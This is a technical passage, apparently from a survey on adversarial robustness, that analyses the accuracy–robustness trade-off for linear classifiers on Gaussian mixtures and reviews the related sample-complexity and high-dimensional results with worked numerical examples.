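For an ℓ2 adversary the worst shift points along w, and the shifted-means formula reduces, as noted earlier, to

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = ε

Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, and the second equation, which restates τ = ε/‖w‖, fixes τ. To see that it has exactly one solution, measure the inputs along the principal axes of the clouds, the perpendicular directions in which the noise is uncorrelated. Rotating the axes doesn't change what an ℓ2 adversary can do. Let mᵢ be the mean along axis i and λᵢ the noise variance there. Squaring the second equation turns it into

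Σᵢ mᵢ² (τ/(λᵢ + τ))² = ε²

The left side rises steadily from 0 towards ‖μ‖² as τ grows, so every budget below ‖μ‖ has one matching τ. Kumano proves the formula this way and credits closely related versions to Bhagoji and colleagues and to Dan and colleagues.

Along axis i, the robust classifier has weight mᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), while the Bayes classifier has weight mᵢ/λᵢ. The two weights are nearly equal when the noise variance λᵢ is far above τ. When λᵢ is far below τ, the robust weight is close to mᵢ/τ, and reducing the noise further would barely increase it. As the budget approaches ‖μ‖, τ grows without limit and w turns towards the direction of μ, which does not depend on the noise.

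Besides acting like extra noise of variance τ in every feature, the attack acts like the regression penalty that Hu and colleagues describe. The same w minimises

½wᵀΣw − w·μ + (τ/2)‖w‖²

The last term is the ridge regression penalty, which is normally used to keep a model from overfitting a small sample, but here a defender needs it even when they know the distribution exactly.

### A loud feature and a quiet one

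Suppose two uncorrelated features have means μ = (1.5, 0.2) and noise variances 1 and 0.01. The second feature has the smaller mean but the higher signal-to-noise ratio, 0.2/0.1 = 2, compared with 1.5 for the first. It has the same distribution as the average of the hundred weak features in the earlier 101-feature example, and the Bayes ratio is again 2.5.

The Bayes weights are (1.5, 20), so w makes an angle of 86° with the loud feature's axis. Setting τ = 0.1 changes the weights to (1.36, 1.82) and reduces the angle to 53°. The corresponding budget is ε = τ‖w‖ ≈ 0.1 × 2.27 ≈ 0.227.

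| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.227 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, w = (1.5, 20) | 99.4% | 75.1% |
| Robust-optimal, w = (1.36, 1.82) | 96.0% | 91.6% |
| Loud feature only | 93.3% | 89.8% |

The distance from each class mean to the boundary explains most of the difference. For the Bayes classifier this distance is 0.31, which is enough without an attack because the noise perpendicular to the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.12. However, the adversary can move a point 0.227 closer to the boundary. Turning the boundary increases the distance to 1.06, so the same budget covers only about a fifth of it. The standard deviation of the perpendicular noise also rises to 0.61, and the classifier makes more random errors as a result.

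The budget is larger than the quiet feature's mean, so the adversary could erase that feature. Under an ℓ∞ attack with this budget, the best rule would drop it. An ℓ2 adversary must divide the budget between the two features, and its best attack removes a fraction τ/(λᵢ + τ) of each mean, which is 91% of the quiet one and 9% of the loud one. The remaining quiet mean is only 0.018, but with noise of 0.1 the feature is still worth using. No feature with a non-zero mean ever loses all its weight under the ℓ2 attack, so standard accuracy falls smoothly, without the kinks that appear under an ℓ∞ attack.

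| Budget ε | τ | Angle of w | Standard accuracy, robust-optimal | Robust accuracy, Bayes | Robust accuracy, robust-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 86° | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 82° | 99.1% | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| 0.16 | 0.03 | 74° | 98.1% | 89.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.23 | 0.1 | 53° | 96.0% | 75.1% | 91.6% |
| 0.40 | 0.3 | 29° | 94.6% | 24.8% | 87.6% |
| 0.78 | 1 | 15° | 94.0% | under 0.1% | 77.3% |

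The angle can fall no further than 8°, the direction of μ, where standard accuracy is 93.7%.

The directions with the least noise needn't line up with single features. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and only the first differs between the classes, with means of ±1. The second feature alone carries no information about the class, but it predicts most of the noise in the first. The Bayes classifier subtracts 0.9 times the second feature from the first, which cancels much of that noise and gives a standard accuracy of 98.9%, compared with 84.1% for the first feature alone. However, the subtraction also lets the adversary change the classifier's output by perturbing the second feature. At ε ≈ 0.61 (τ = 0.5), the rule with the highest robust accuracy subtracts only 0.6 times the second feature. Its standard accuracy is 97.1%, and its robust accuracy is 70.9%,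 compared with 66.3% for the Bayes classifier.

### When the boundary turns

Kumano shows that, for every positive budget below ‖μ‖, the robust-optimal classifier has lower standard accuracy than the Bayes classifier if μ has non-zero components in at least two eigenspaces of Σ. Otherwise the two classifiers are the same. An eigenspace groups the principal axes that share a noise variance, so the condition requires signal at two or more noise levels. In the proof, going from the robust-optimal rule to the Bayes rule multiplies the weight on axis i by 1 + τ/λᵢ. The direction stays the same only if this factor is equal on every axis that carries signal, which for positive τ requires equal variances on those axes.

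The noise level along a principal axis matters only if the means differ along that axis, so the boundary does not turn when the means differ along a single principal axis, whether the noise there is low or high. Dobriban and colleagues prove an optimality result of this kind for a μ that lies in the directions with the least noise.

The condition determines whether there is a cost, but not how large it is. For small budgets, a short calculation (not in Kumano's paper) gives

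loss in standard ratio ≈ S τ² V / 2

where S is the Bayes ratio and V is the variance of 1/λᵢ across the axes, with each axis weighted by its share mᵢ²/λᵢ of S². V is zero exactly when all the signal sits at one noise level. Since τ is roughly proportional to ε when ε is small, the loss grows with ε², as it did for features of unequal strength.

The approximation fails once τ is no longer small compared with the smallest variance among the features that carry signal. In the example with variances 1 and 0.01, it predicts a loss of 0.0028 at τ = 0.001, close to the true loss of 0.0026. At τ = 0.1 it predicts a loss of 28, which is impossible because the ratio is only 2.5. The true loss is 0.75. Whether a budget is small or large therefore depends on the low-noise directions, however far apart the classes are along the high-noise ones.

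### One model for many Gaussian tasks

Adversarial training on the task at hand is the usual way to find the robust-optimal direction. In an October 2026 paper, Kumano examines whether a model can learn the rule once and apply it to tasks it has not seen.

The model is a linear transformer. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items and combines information across them in a step called attention. In a linear transformer, this step contains no non-linear function. The sequence contains N labelled examples of a two-class problem and one unlabelled query, and the model outputs a prediction for the query. Its weights stay fixed from task to task, so it must work out each new task from the examples alone, which is called in-context learning. Every task is a Gaussian mixture with the same μ and Σ, rotated at random. The adversary perturbs only the query.

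Pretraining minimises the average loss over T such tasks. The features with signal have k different noise levels. If pretraining is adversarial and the model has at least k layers, then with high probability its robust error on a new task exceeds the lowest possible robust error by at most a constant times (1/√T + 1/N). The number of layers matters because the robust-optimal w is a weighted sum of k terms, μ, Σμ, Σ²μ and so on, and each layer can add one more term.

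Standard pretraining leads to the Bayes direction instead. If μ meets the two-eigenspace condition, the resulting model's robust error stays above the optimum by a fixed amount, even with unlimited tasks and examples per task. Under the same condition and in the same limit, the adversarially pretrained model loses a fixed amount of standard accuracy.

Kumano checked this on simulated tasks with 100 features and an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. After a suitable rotation, ten features carry signal. Their means rise from 0.1 to 1 and their variances from 0.01 to 10, so the features with the weakest signal also have the least noise. The table compares the accuracies of ten-layer models, pretrained on 1,000 tasks with 1,000 examples each, with the accuracies this section's formulas give for the same mixture.

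| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, from the formula | 99.3% | 5.4% |
| Transformer, standard pretraining | 98.4% | 45.1% |
| Robust-optimal, from the formula | 94.3% | 77.8% |
| Transformer, adversarial pretraining | 94.0% | 77.6% |

The adversarially pretrained model comes within half a point of the optimum on both measures. The standard model is less accurate than the Bayes classifier but far more robust, so it has not fully learned to use the low-noise features. Its robust accuracy varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

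With only ten examples per task, the two kinds of pretraining gave almost equal standard accuracy, 84.6% and 84.8%. The standard model's advantage appeared only when it had enough examples to find the low-noise directions.

Kumano also pretrained transformers with ordinary attention on pairs of image classes and tested them on classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, adversarial pretraining lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6% and raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, standard accuracy fell further, from 77.4% to 67.0%, while robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%. The adversary perturbed a compressed version of each image (its leading principal components) rather than the pixels. These results fit the Gaussian account, but the experiment did not measure whether the models stopped using quiet directions, and the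 drop in standard accuracy could have other causes. The theory also assumes that all tasks share one μ and one Σ up to rotation, which is unlikely for pairs of image classes.

### Vulnerability as a mismatch of two distances

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues used the same mixture to explain why accurate classifiers are fragile. They compare two measures of a change to an input. The adversary's budget limits the change's Euclidean length, while the classifier responds to its length relative to the noise, the Σ⁻¹-distance, which makes a small step long in a direction with little noise. They describe a non-robust feature as a direction in which a step is short in Euclidean length but long in Σ⁻¹-distance.

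Their learner fits Gaussians instead of minimising classification errors. It chooses a mean and a covariance that make the training data as probable as possible, and then classifies with the Bayes rule for that fit. In the robust version, an adversary first moves each input, within an ℓ2 budget, to wherever the fitted Gaussian makes it least probable. For budgets below some limit, the learned mean is still the true one, but the learned variance along an axis with true variance λ becomes

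λ/2 + κ + √(λκ + λ²/4)

where κ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. (The paper writes it as 1/λ, with λ as a multiplier.) Along loud axes this adds about 2κ to the true variance. Along very quiet ones it adds only slightly more than κ, but that can be many times the variance they had. The learned clouds become rounder, and the classifier relies less on quiet directions.

This is close, but not identical, to adding noise of variance τ to every feature. With signal at two noise levels, both formulas give the same range of directions, but at different budgets. With three or more, they generally give different directions, because the likelihood-based adversary makes an input improbable instead of pushing it across the boundary. The result is exact only in the limit of many features, because the paper's appendix restricts the adversary to perturbations that are linear in the input's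 deviation from its class mean and limits their average squared length rather than the length of each one.

Ilyas and colleagues also calculate how much an attack worsens the fit of the ordinary, non-robust learner. Here the adversary has no fixed budget and pays a price C for the size of its perturbation. Each axis with variance λ contributes

(Cλ/(Cλ − 1))² − 1

which grows without limit as Cλ falls towards 1, so the quietest axis can dominate the total. For two axes with C = 2 and variances of 1 and 1, the total is 6. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6, it is about 36. For a fixed total variance, round clouds always give the lowest value.

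They conclude that vulnerability arises "exactly as a misalignment" of the two distances. That is too strong, since even round clouds have a vulnerability of 6 in this example. The measure also doesn't involve μ, so long, thin clouds score badly even when the means differ along only one axis. In that case, by Kumano's condition, robustness doesn't lower standard accuracy.

The gradient of a linear classifier's score with respect to the input is w. Their third result is that the largest angle between w and μ, over all choices of μ, can be smaller after robust training. They offer this as a reason why the gradients of robust image models look more meaningful to people. For the rule (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, a few lines of calculus give a stronger result, that for any μ the angle never grows as the budget rises. In the example with variances 1 and 0.01, it falls from 78° to 46° at a budget of 0.227.

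In the Gaussian setting that Ilyas and colleagues study, robust training can prevent the learner from finding the most accurate classifier, but they don't treat this loss of accuracy as inevitable. They also describe a similar distribution on which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and one of them is also perfectly robust. On that distribution, any standard loss function leads to an accurate classifier that is not robust, and only robust training finds the one that is both.

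### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Images have many pixels but vary in far fewer ways. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cite estimates that MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, vary in about 14 dimensions, and that the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 colour values, vary in about 35. They argue that this low-dimensional structure weakens the trade-off.

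In this model, k hidden variables z generate the d features. The vector z comes from one of two round Gaussians with means ±μ and unit variance, and x = φ(Wz), where W is a d × k matrix and φ is an increasing function applied to each feature. If φ is the identity, x is a Gaussian mixture with means ±Wμ and covariance WWᵀ. This covariance has no noise in d − k directions, which could be the worst case if the means differed in those directions. They don't, so the Bayes classifier doesn't need to use them.

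What matters is the quietest direction within the surface. The standard deviation there is σ_min(W), the smallest non-zero singular value of W. Any w that lies within the surface has √(wᵀΣw) ≥ σ_min(W)‖w‖, so an ℓ2 attack lowers its signal-to-noise ratio by at most ε/σ_min(W). The normal density is at most 1/√(2π), and therefore

standard accuracy − robust accuracy ≤ ε / (√(2π) σ_min(W))

for the Bayes classifier. If ε/σ_min(W) tends to zero as d grows, the gap closes, and the Bayes classifier becomes nearly optimal under attack as well. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove this for any φ whose slope stays above a positive constant, and for a second model in which the label depends on z through a logistic or similar function. For an ℓp adversary with p ≥ 2, the quantity that must vanish is ε d^(1/2 − 1/p)/σ_min(W).

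Suppose every feature has variance 1 and the noise is equally strong in all k directions of the surface. The total variance d is then spread over k directions, so each has variance d/k. As d/k grows, an ℓ2 perturbation of fixed size becomes negligible relative to the noise. With d = 784, k = 14 and ε = 1, the bound on the gap is 5.3 percentage points.

In this example, though, robustness doesn't reduce standard accuracy. All the signal sits at one noise level, so the Bayes classifier is robust-optimal at every budget and for every d/k. A larger d/k reduces the harm that an attack does to that classifier. In Javanmard and Mehrabi's simulations, W has random entries, so the noise levels differ and the boundary can turn. A larger d/k then both raises the noise levels in the surface's directions and makes them more alike.

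Low-dimensional structure prevents the trade-off only if the redundancy amplifies every direction that carries signal, including the weakest. Suppose the example with variances 1 and 0.01 lies on a plane in a space of 1,000 features. Then d/k is 500, but σ_min is still 0.1, and an ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 0.227 causes exactly the same trade-off as before.

The adversary's norm matters too. For an ℓ∞ adversary in the equal-noise example, the gap closes only if ε√k goes to zero, but ε√k does not shrink as features are added, because the attack grows as fast as the signal. Increasing d/k therefore doesn't close the gap when the budget per pixel is fixed, as it usually is in image attacks.

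The structure does not protect a classifier that uses only one feature. Javanmard and Mehrabi show that such a classifier keeps a gap between standard and robust accuracy, whatever d and k are. At ε = 1, the gap is at least 26 percentage points by their bound. The Bayes classifier does better because it combines many features that repeat the same information.

A defender who doesn't know W can still get a small gap. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that when φ is the identity, adversarial training of a linear classifier closes the gap under the same condition on σ_min(W). Any component of the weight vector perpendicular to the surface has no effect on predictions for unaltered data but makes them easier for an adversary to change. Adversarial training therefore removes it without lowering standard accuracy, whereas ordinary training need not remove it. The theorem shows that the trained classifier's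 standard and robust accuracies converge, but not how high they are.

Their test on digits offers limited support. They fitted mixtures of low-dimensional Gaussians to MNIST's zeros and sixes and generated new images from the fit, so that they could compute the Bayes classifier exactly. For each dimension, they then attacked one generated image of a six, raising the ℓ2 budget until that classifier failed. It failed at 22.6 with one dimension, 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred. The decline agrees with the theory, but these are single images, and the perturbations came from a separate neural network instead of being optimised against the Bayes classifier. Two MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be at most 28 apart in ℓ2 distance, so an attack that needs 22.6 was probably far from the strongest available. The fitted zeros and sixes also lie near separate surfaces, whereas in the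 theorem both classes lie on the same surface.

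## Learning the classifier from few samples

In the cases so far, the defender has mostly known the distribution, so more data could not have recovered the lost standard accuracy. A real defender has to estimate the class means from examples, and robust accuracy can require far more examples than standard accuracy does. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* studies spherical, well-separated Gaussian classes, where the defender lacks data but does not have to choose between the classifier with the best standard accuracy and the one with the best robust accuracy.

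### One example can be enough without an attack

The mean μ has length √d, and the noise in each feature has standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). The learner's weight vector û is the average of yx over the training examples.

Suppose there are a million features, each with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 20, and an ℓ∞ adversary can shift each feature by up to ε = 0.25. The Bayes classifier weights all features equally. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 50, or 37.5 under attack, so it practically never errs.

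With a single training example, each learned weight is 1 plus an error with standard deviation 20, and w makes an angle of 87° with μ. The classifier still classifies 99.4% of unaltered inputs correctly. The correct part of the weights adds 1,000,000 to the mean margin, while the errors have random signs and largely cancel, changing it by only about 20,000. The errors also make w about 20 times longer, which amplifies the noise in new inputs and cuts the ratio of the mean margin to its standard deviation from 50 to 2.5, which is still high enough to give that accuracy.

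An adversary who knows w can prevent this cancellation by pushing every feature against the sign of its weight. The weights have an average magnitude of 16, so the attack lowers the margin by 0.25 × 16 × 1,000,000, or about 4 million, which is four times the signal. The table gives typical accuracies for larger samples.

| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | under 0.1% |
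| 10 | almost 100% | 1.5% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 82.5% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 98.4% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 99.9% |

Averaging n examples divides the error in each weight by √n. The average magnitude of a weight is then about 0.8σ/√n, as long as the error is much larger than the signal. The attack cancels the signal when ε times this magnitude equals 1, which happens at n ≈ 0.64ε²σ², or 16 examples here. If σ grows like d^(1/4), this number of examples grows like ε²√d.

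The paper's theorems have the same form. One example is enough for a standard error of at most 1% with high probability. For budgets ε up to 1/4, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for a robust error of at most 1%. No extra data is needed when ε is below about d^(−1/4)/4.

### Why other learning methods also need more data

The paper also proves that every learning method fails if n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. For this result, each feature's mean comes from a standard normal distribution, and the learner knows the distribution but not the values drawn.

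After n examples, the learner's best estimate of μ is û·n/(n + σ²). Given these examples, new positive inputs follow a Gaussian centred at this estimate, and new negative inputs follow one centred at its negative. If no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract the estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution given the examples, so no classifier learned from them does better than chance. Each coordinate of the estimate has variance n/(n + σ²), and the largest of the d coordinates is typically about √(2 log d) standard deviations from zero. The attack therefore works until n reaches roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d).

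The attack needs no knowledge of the classifier. One perturbation per class, computed from the training data, works against every learning method.

The logarithm makes the bound weak in moderate dimensions. With d, σ and ε as in the example, the paper's simplified version shows only that more than 0.2 examples are needed, while averaging needs about 25. The bound proves that the number of examples needed grows with dimension, but it doesn't rule out a method that needs fewer examples than averaging at this dimension.

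Prior knowledge can also remove the requirement. A learner who knew that all million features had the same mean would only have to find its sign, and one example would be enough. The paper notes that its bound applies to methods that must work for most values of μ, so the bound might not apply to a method with suitable prior information about real images.

The number of examples needed also depends on the type of data. In the paper's second model, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches its class pattern slightly more than half the time. Rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any ℓ∞ attack with a budget below 1, so one example is again enough. Linear classifiers without this step still need many more examples.

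The paper's neural network experiments are consistent with both models. On SVHN, a large collection of house-number photographs, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. Adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images even under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images, so much of its error under attack came from a failure to generalise.

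### Robustness and accuracy can still agree

Carmon et al. (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, point out that standard and robust accuracy align in this Gaussian model. An ℓ∞ attack can lower a linear classifier's ratio by at most ε√d/σ, which is 12.5 in the example. Any linear classifier with a standard ratio of 15 therefore has a robust accuracy above 99%.

Standard accuracy is practically 100% long before the ratio reaches 15. A learner using a standard test can therefore barely distinguish a ratio of 5 from one of 15, although the attack makes the first classifier useless and leaves the second nearly perfect. Improving the estimate of μ improves both accuracies, but only the gain in robust accuracy is large enough to see.

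### The rate at which the error falls

The excess robust error of the method of Dan and colleagues, which works from estimates of μ and Σ, shrinks in proportion to d/n. It also depends on the best attacked signal-to-noise ratio R (their own measure is 2R). For any shared covariance and a wide range of adversaries, the excess is at most a constant times

R · e^(−R²/2) · d/n

The estimation errors lower the attacked ratio by an amount of order Rd/n. The resulting loss of accuracy is this reduction times the normal density at R, which is proportional to e^(−R²/2). When R is large, few inputs lie close enough to the boundary for a small reduction to cause them to be misclassified.

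The lower bound has the same exponential and d/n factors as the upper bound, and differs only in slower-growing factors of R. To prove it, Dan and colleagues let the adversary apply the fixed shift from the population argument. The learner then faces a standard problem with signal-to-noise ratio R, and known results limit how fast any method can solve it. So, up to those slower-growing factors, learning a robust classifier is as hard as learning a standard one for clouds that have been shifted closer together.

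In the example with 101 features and ε = 0.2, the best ratio was 2.5 without an attack and 1.3 with one. The exponential factors differ by a multiple of e^((2.5² − 1.3²)/2), or about 10. Ignoring constants and the slower factors, a robust learner needs about ten times as many examples as a standard learner to come equally close to its own optimum.

These rates apply when the number of samples n is large compared with the number of features d. The method inverts the estimated covariance matrix, which is impossible when n is no larger than d, so the rates do not cover a case like 25 examples with a million features.

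### Unlabelled examples can fill the gap

The extra examples don't need labels. Carmon and colleagues use self-training, which learns a first classifier from the labelled examples and uses it to label the unlabelled ones. The learner then averages the newly labelled inputs to get the final w.

If the first classifier mislabels a share e of these inputs, the average is about (1 − 2e)μ plus noise. Wrong labels shrink the signal but barely change its direction, and more examples reduce the noise as usual. In the million-feature example, a classifier learned from one labelled input gets 99.4% of labels right, so about 25 unlabelled inputs are nearly as good as 25 labelled ones. If a third of the labels were wrong, the signal would shrink to a third of its size and the learner would need nine times as many inputs.

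Carmon and colleagues choose σ so that n₀ labelled examples give a standard error of at most one third. A robust error below 0.1% takes about 4ε²√(d/n₀) times as many labelled examples. Alternatively, n₀ labelled examples are enough if the learner also has 288ε²√(d/n₀) times as many unlabelled ones. Some unlabelled inputs may be irrelevant, meaning they contain noise but no signal. If only a share α is relevant, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs, and therefore 1/α² times as many unlabelled inputs in total.

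Two other papers reached similar conclusions. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) shows that, in a simple model, the number of samples needed to learn from unlabelled data matches the fully supervised requirement up to constant factors. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into one part for accuracy and another for the stability of predictions under perturbation. The stability part does not involve the true label, so a learner can reduce it with unlabelled data.

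On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones. Robust accuracy rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and standard accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. More data therefore recovered some of the standard accuracy that the earlier robust model lacked. Standard self-training on the same images gave 96.4% standard accuracy but no robustness, so the new robust model was still almost seven points behind in standard accuracy.

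Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, reuse the Gaussian model to motivate a new training method for neural networks. Their theorem states that the gap between standard and robust learning grows like √d/log d, and that about √d unlabelled points can close it. The gap must be in the number of examples, since an error cannot exceed 1, although they describe it as a gap in error. The estimator in the theorem is the self-training rule of Carmon and colleagues.

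Wang and colleagues offer this as theoretical support for reconciling accuracy and robustness, but the two do not conflict in the model. The theorem also assumes fresh unlabelled inputs, while methods of this kind, as they note, usually use altered copies of the training images. In the Gaussian model, a copy of an input repeats its noise, so averaging over copies would not reduce the estimation error.

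### When more data widens the gap

More data brings adversarial training closer to the classifier that minimises its expected loss. If that classifier has lower standard accuracy than the Bayes classifier, more data can widen the gap between robust and standard models. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, study this with the linear loss, the negative of the margin. The features are independent, the adversary's perturbations are bounded in ℓ∞ norm, and each weight is at most W in absolute value.

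In this setting, both methods set each feature's weight separately. Ordinary training gives a feature the weight W or −W, according to the sign of its average ûᵢ over the labelled examples. Adversarial training does the same if |ûᵢ| is larger than ε, and otherwise sets the weight to zero. With very few noisy examples, most averages are large by chance, so the two methods choose almost the same weights. With more examples, the averages get closer to their true values, so adversarial training discards more features and the gap in standard loss grows.

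If the budget ε is below every feature's mean, the averages eventually settle above ε and the gap closes. For one feature with mean 1, noise of standard deviation 2 and a budget of 0.9, the gap grows until about 25 examples. The closer the budget is to the mean, the longer the gap keeps growing. If ε exceeds every mean, the gap grows with every example and approaches a positive limit.

Chen and colleagues give a limit that is twice the correct value. Their formula implies that adversarial training reverses the sign of a weak feature's weight instead of setting the weight to zero, but a zero weight has a lower training loss under attack. The correction halves the gap at every sample size, so it does not affect when the gap grows or shrinks.

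It matters more for *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, a follow-up by Min, Chen and Karbasi that considers the robust model's standard loss by itself, under the same loss and constraint. They report three regimes. Against a weak adversary, more data always lowers the loss. Against a medium one, whose budget is slightly below the means, the loss falls, rises and then falls again as data is added. Against a strong one, whose budget is at least as large as the means, the loss eventually rises and does not fall again.

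A direct calculation does not reproduce the medium regime. The average weight of a feature is W times the difference between the probability that ûᵢ exceeds ε and the probability that it is below −ε. When the mean is above ε, more data raises the first probability and lowers the second, so the standard loss falls with every example. The medium regime's rise in loss appears only if weak features get reversed weights. The strong regime still appears for budgets above the means, because with few samples some features get useful weights by chance, and more data removes them.

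Min and colleagues also study settings that do not depend on this formula. One is a distribution on pairs of points, one from each class, separated by a distance of 2m. A classifier trained by counting errors has no standard error if ε is below 2m. If ε is larger, its standard error grows with every training example, because the learner moves the boundary so far from each training point that it misclassifies the opposite point. In simulations with one Gaussian feature and a classifier that chooses only a threshold, they again found all three patterns.

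In these strong regimes, the adversary can make the two classes indistinguishable, so no classifier does better than chance under attack. A defender would have little reason to train against such a budget. The loss of their support vector machine rises at a lower budget, 0.7, with two features of mean 1. But equal means leave the best direction unchanged, so the loss may be rising only because the weights shrink, with no fall in accuracy.

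### More data can lower accuracy when a defence exists

The 101-feature mixture gives a clearer example, because a defender there can reach 90% robust accuracy. If we keep the linear loss but replace the cap on the weights with a penalty of half the squared length of w, ordinary training gives w = û. Adversarial training soft-thresholds û by ε, just as the robust-optimal rule soft-thresholds μ. The table gives accuracies for ε = 0.2, approximated by replacing the sums over features with their expected values.

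| Training examples | Standard accuracy, ordinary | Standard accuracy, adversarial | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.9% | 94.0% | 49.3% | 65.5% |
| 20 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 62.2% | 77.4% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 96.9% | 72.8% | 84.7% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 96.8% | 76.1% | 87.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 95.2% | 78.0% | 90.0% |
| Unlimited | 99.4% | 93.3% | 78.2% | 90.3% |

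The adversarially trained classifier's standard accuracy peaks at about 60 examples and then falls by more than 3 points, while its robust accuracy keeps rising. The weak features have means equal to the perturbation budget, so about half of their sample averages exceed the budget at any sample size, but the excess shrinks as the sample grows. A classifier trained on few examples therefore keeps some weight on these features by chance, which helps its standard accuracy. That weight disappears with unlimited data, in line with the population analysis.

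### When adversarial training raises standard accuracy

Soft-thresholding can also remove weights that are only estimation error. Suppose one feature has mean 1.5, a thousand others have mean zero, and all have noise variance 1. With 20 training examples, ordinary training has a standard accuracy of about 62%, because the thousand useless weights add a lot of noise. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 sets most of these weights to zero and has a standard accuracy of about 90%. With unlimited data, both methods use only the informative feature and reach 93.3%.

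Here the attack acts as a regulariser, keeping the learner from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. The benefit depends on the useless features having averages below the budget and the useful feature having one above it. An ℓ1 penalty on w would have the same effect without an adversary.

On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few training images, but that ordinarily trained networks had higher standard accuracy when there were many. Min and colleagues also cite experiments in which training on perturbed inputs improved standard accuracy, as long as the perturbations were too small to push inputs across the class boundary. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) combines robust training with self-training on unlabelled data. In its regression experiments, this gave lower robust test error than either ordinary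 training or robust training on the labelled data alone.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With little data, adversarial training can reduce even robust accuracy, the accuracy under attack that it is meant to protect. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) prove this for linear classifiers in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*. In a simple case, one feature always equals m·y, and many others are pure noise with standard deviation σ. The adversary can change only the informative feature, by up to ε, which is less than m. A classifier that uses this feature alone is always right, even under attack.

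The learner chooses the unit vector w that maximizes the smallest margin in the training set. When there are fewer examples than noise features, some combination of the noise features separates the training examples by chance. Let γ be the largest margin such a combination can give. Ordinary training then weights the informative feature and this combination in the ratio m to γ. Under attack, the informative feature contributes only m − ε to each margin, so adversarial training uses the ratio m − ε to γ.

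Adversarial training thus shifts weight to the noise, which the adversary cannot change but which does not help classify new inputs. This multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 1 − ε/m, both with and without an attack. With m = 4, ε = 2, σ = 1, ten examples and a thousand noise features, γ is about 10, and adversarial training lowers standard accuracy from about 95% to 79% and robust accuracy from about 79% to 66%. With enough examples, no combination of the noise features separates the training set, and both methods find the perfect classifier.

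## Training in high dimension: exact accuracy curves

The learning rates in the previous section hold only up to unknown constants, so a defender with 400 features and 800 examples can't use them to predict accuracy. The exact accuracy is known in the limit where the number of examples n and the number of features d grow together and n/d stays fixed. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) derive it for the Gaussian mixture in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020) contains a parallel analysis.

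### Why the accuracies converge

The distance between the class means stays fixed as d grows. In the numbers below, each class has unit variance in every direction and ‖μ‖₂ = 1, so the Bayes classifier has 84.1% standard accuracy.

The simplest learner again sets w to û, the average of yx. Each coordinate of û has a random error with variance 1/n, so the squared length of the error vector is close to d/n. In high dimension, this sum of many small terms barely varies from one training set to the next, and the error is almost perpendicular to μ. The cosine of the angle between û and μ therefore converges to √(n/(n + d)), and standard accuracy converges to Φ(√(n/(n + d))). When n = d, this limit is 76.0%.

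If n grew faster than d, the estimation error would vanish and the population results would hold. If n grew more slowly, accuracy would fall to 50%. When the ratio n/d is fixed, estimation error and the attack both affect accuracy.

An adversarially trained w has no such simple formula, but its two accuracies still depend on only three numbers: its overlap with μ, its length and its dual norm. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that all three converge and show how to compute the limits.

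### From a large random problem to a few equations

The dual-norm formula first removes the adversary's maximisation, leaving the average of L(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗) to minimise over w. We then give each training margin its own variable and add multipliers that force these variables to equal the true margins. This turns the minimisation into a min-max problem in which the n × d random matrix appears in a single product, with the multipliers on one side and w on the other.

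For problems of this form, the convex Gaussian min-max theorem replaces the random table with two random vectors, one with an entry for each example and one with an entry for each feature, without changing the limits of interest. The new problem depends on w only through its overlap, length and dual norm, and sums over examples or features converge to expected values. This reduces it to a min-max problem in a few scalars, which a computer can solve quickly.

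For an ℓ2 attack, a rough argument leads to the same equation. Let w have length 1 and overlap u with μ. If w ignored the noise in the training set, each training margin would be u + G, where G is a standard normal variable. A learner that wants every margin to be at least κ must make up the shortfalls by tilting w towards the training noise. The part of w perpendicular to μ has squared length 1 − u², and with d directions to choose from, the squares of the adjustments it can make add up to about d(1 − u²). A smallest margin of κ is therefore attainable if some u satisfies

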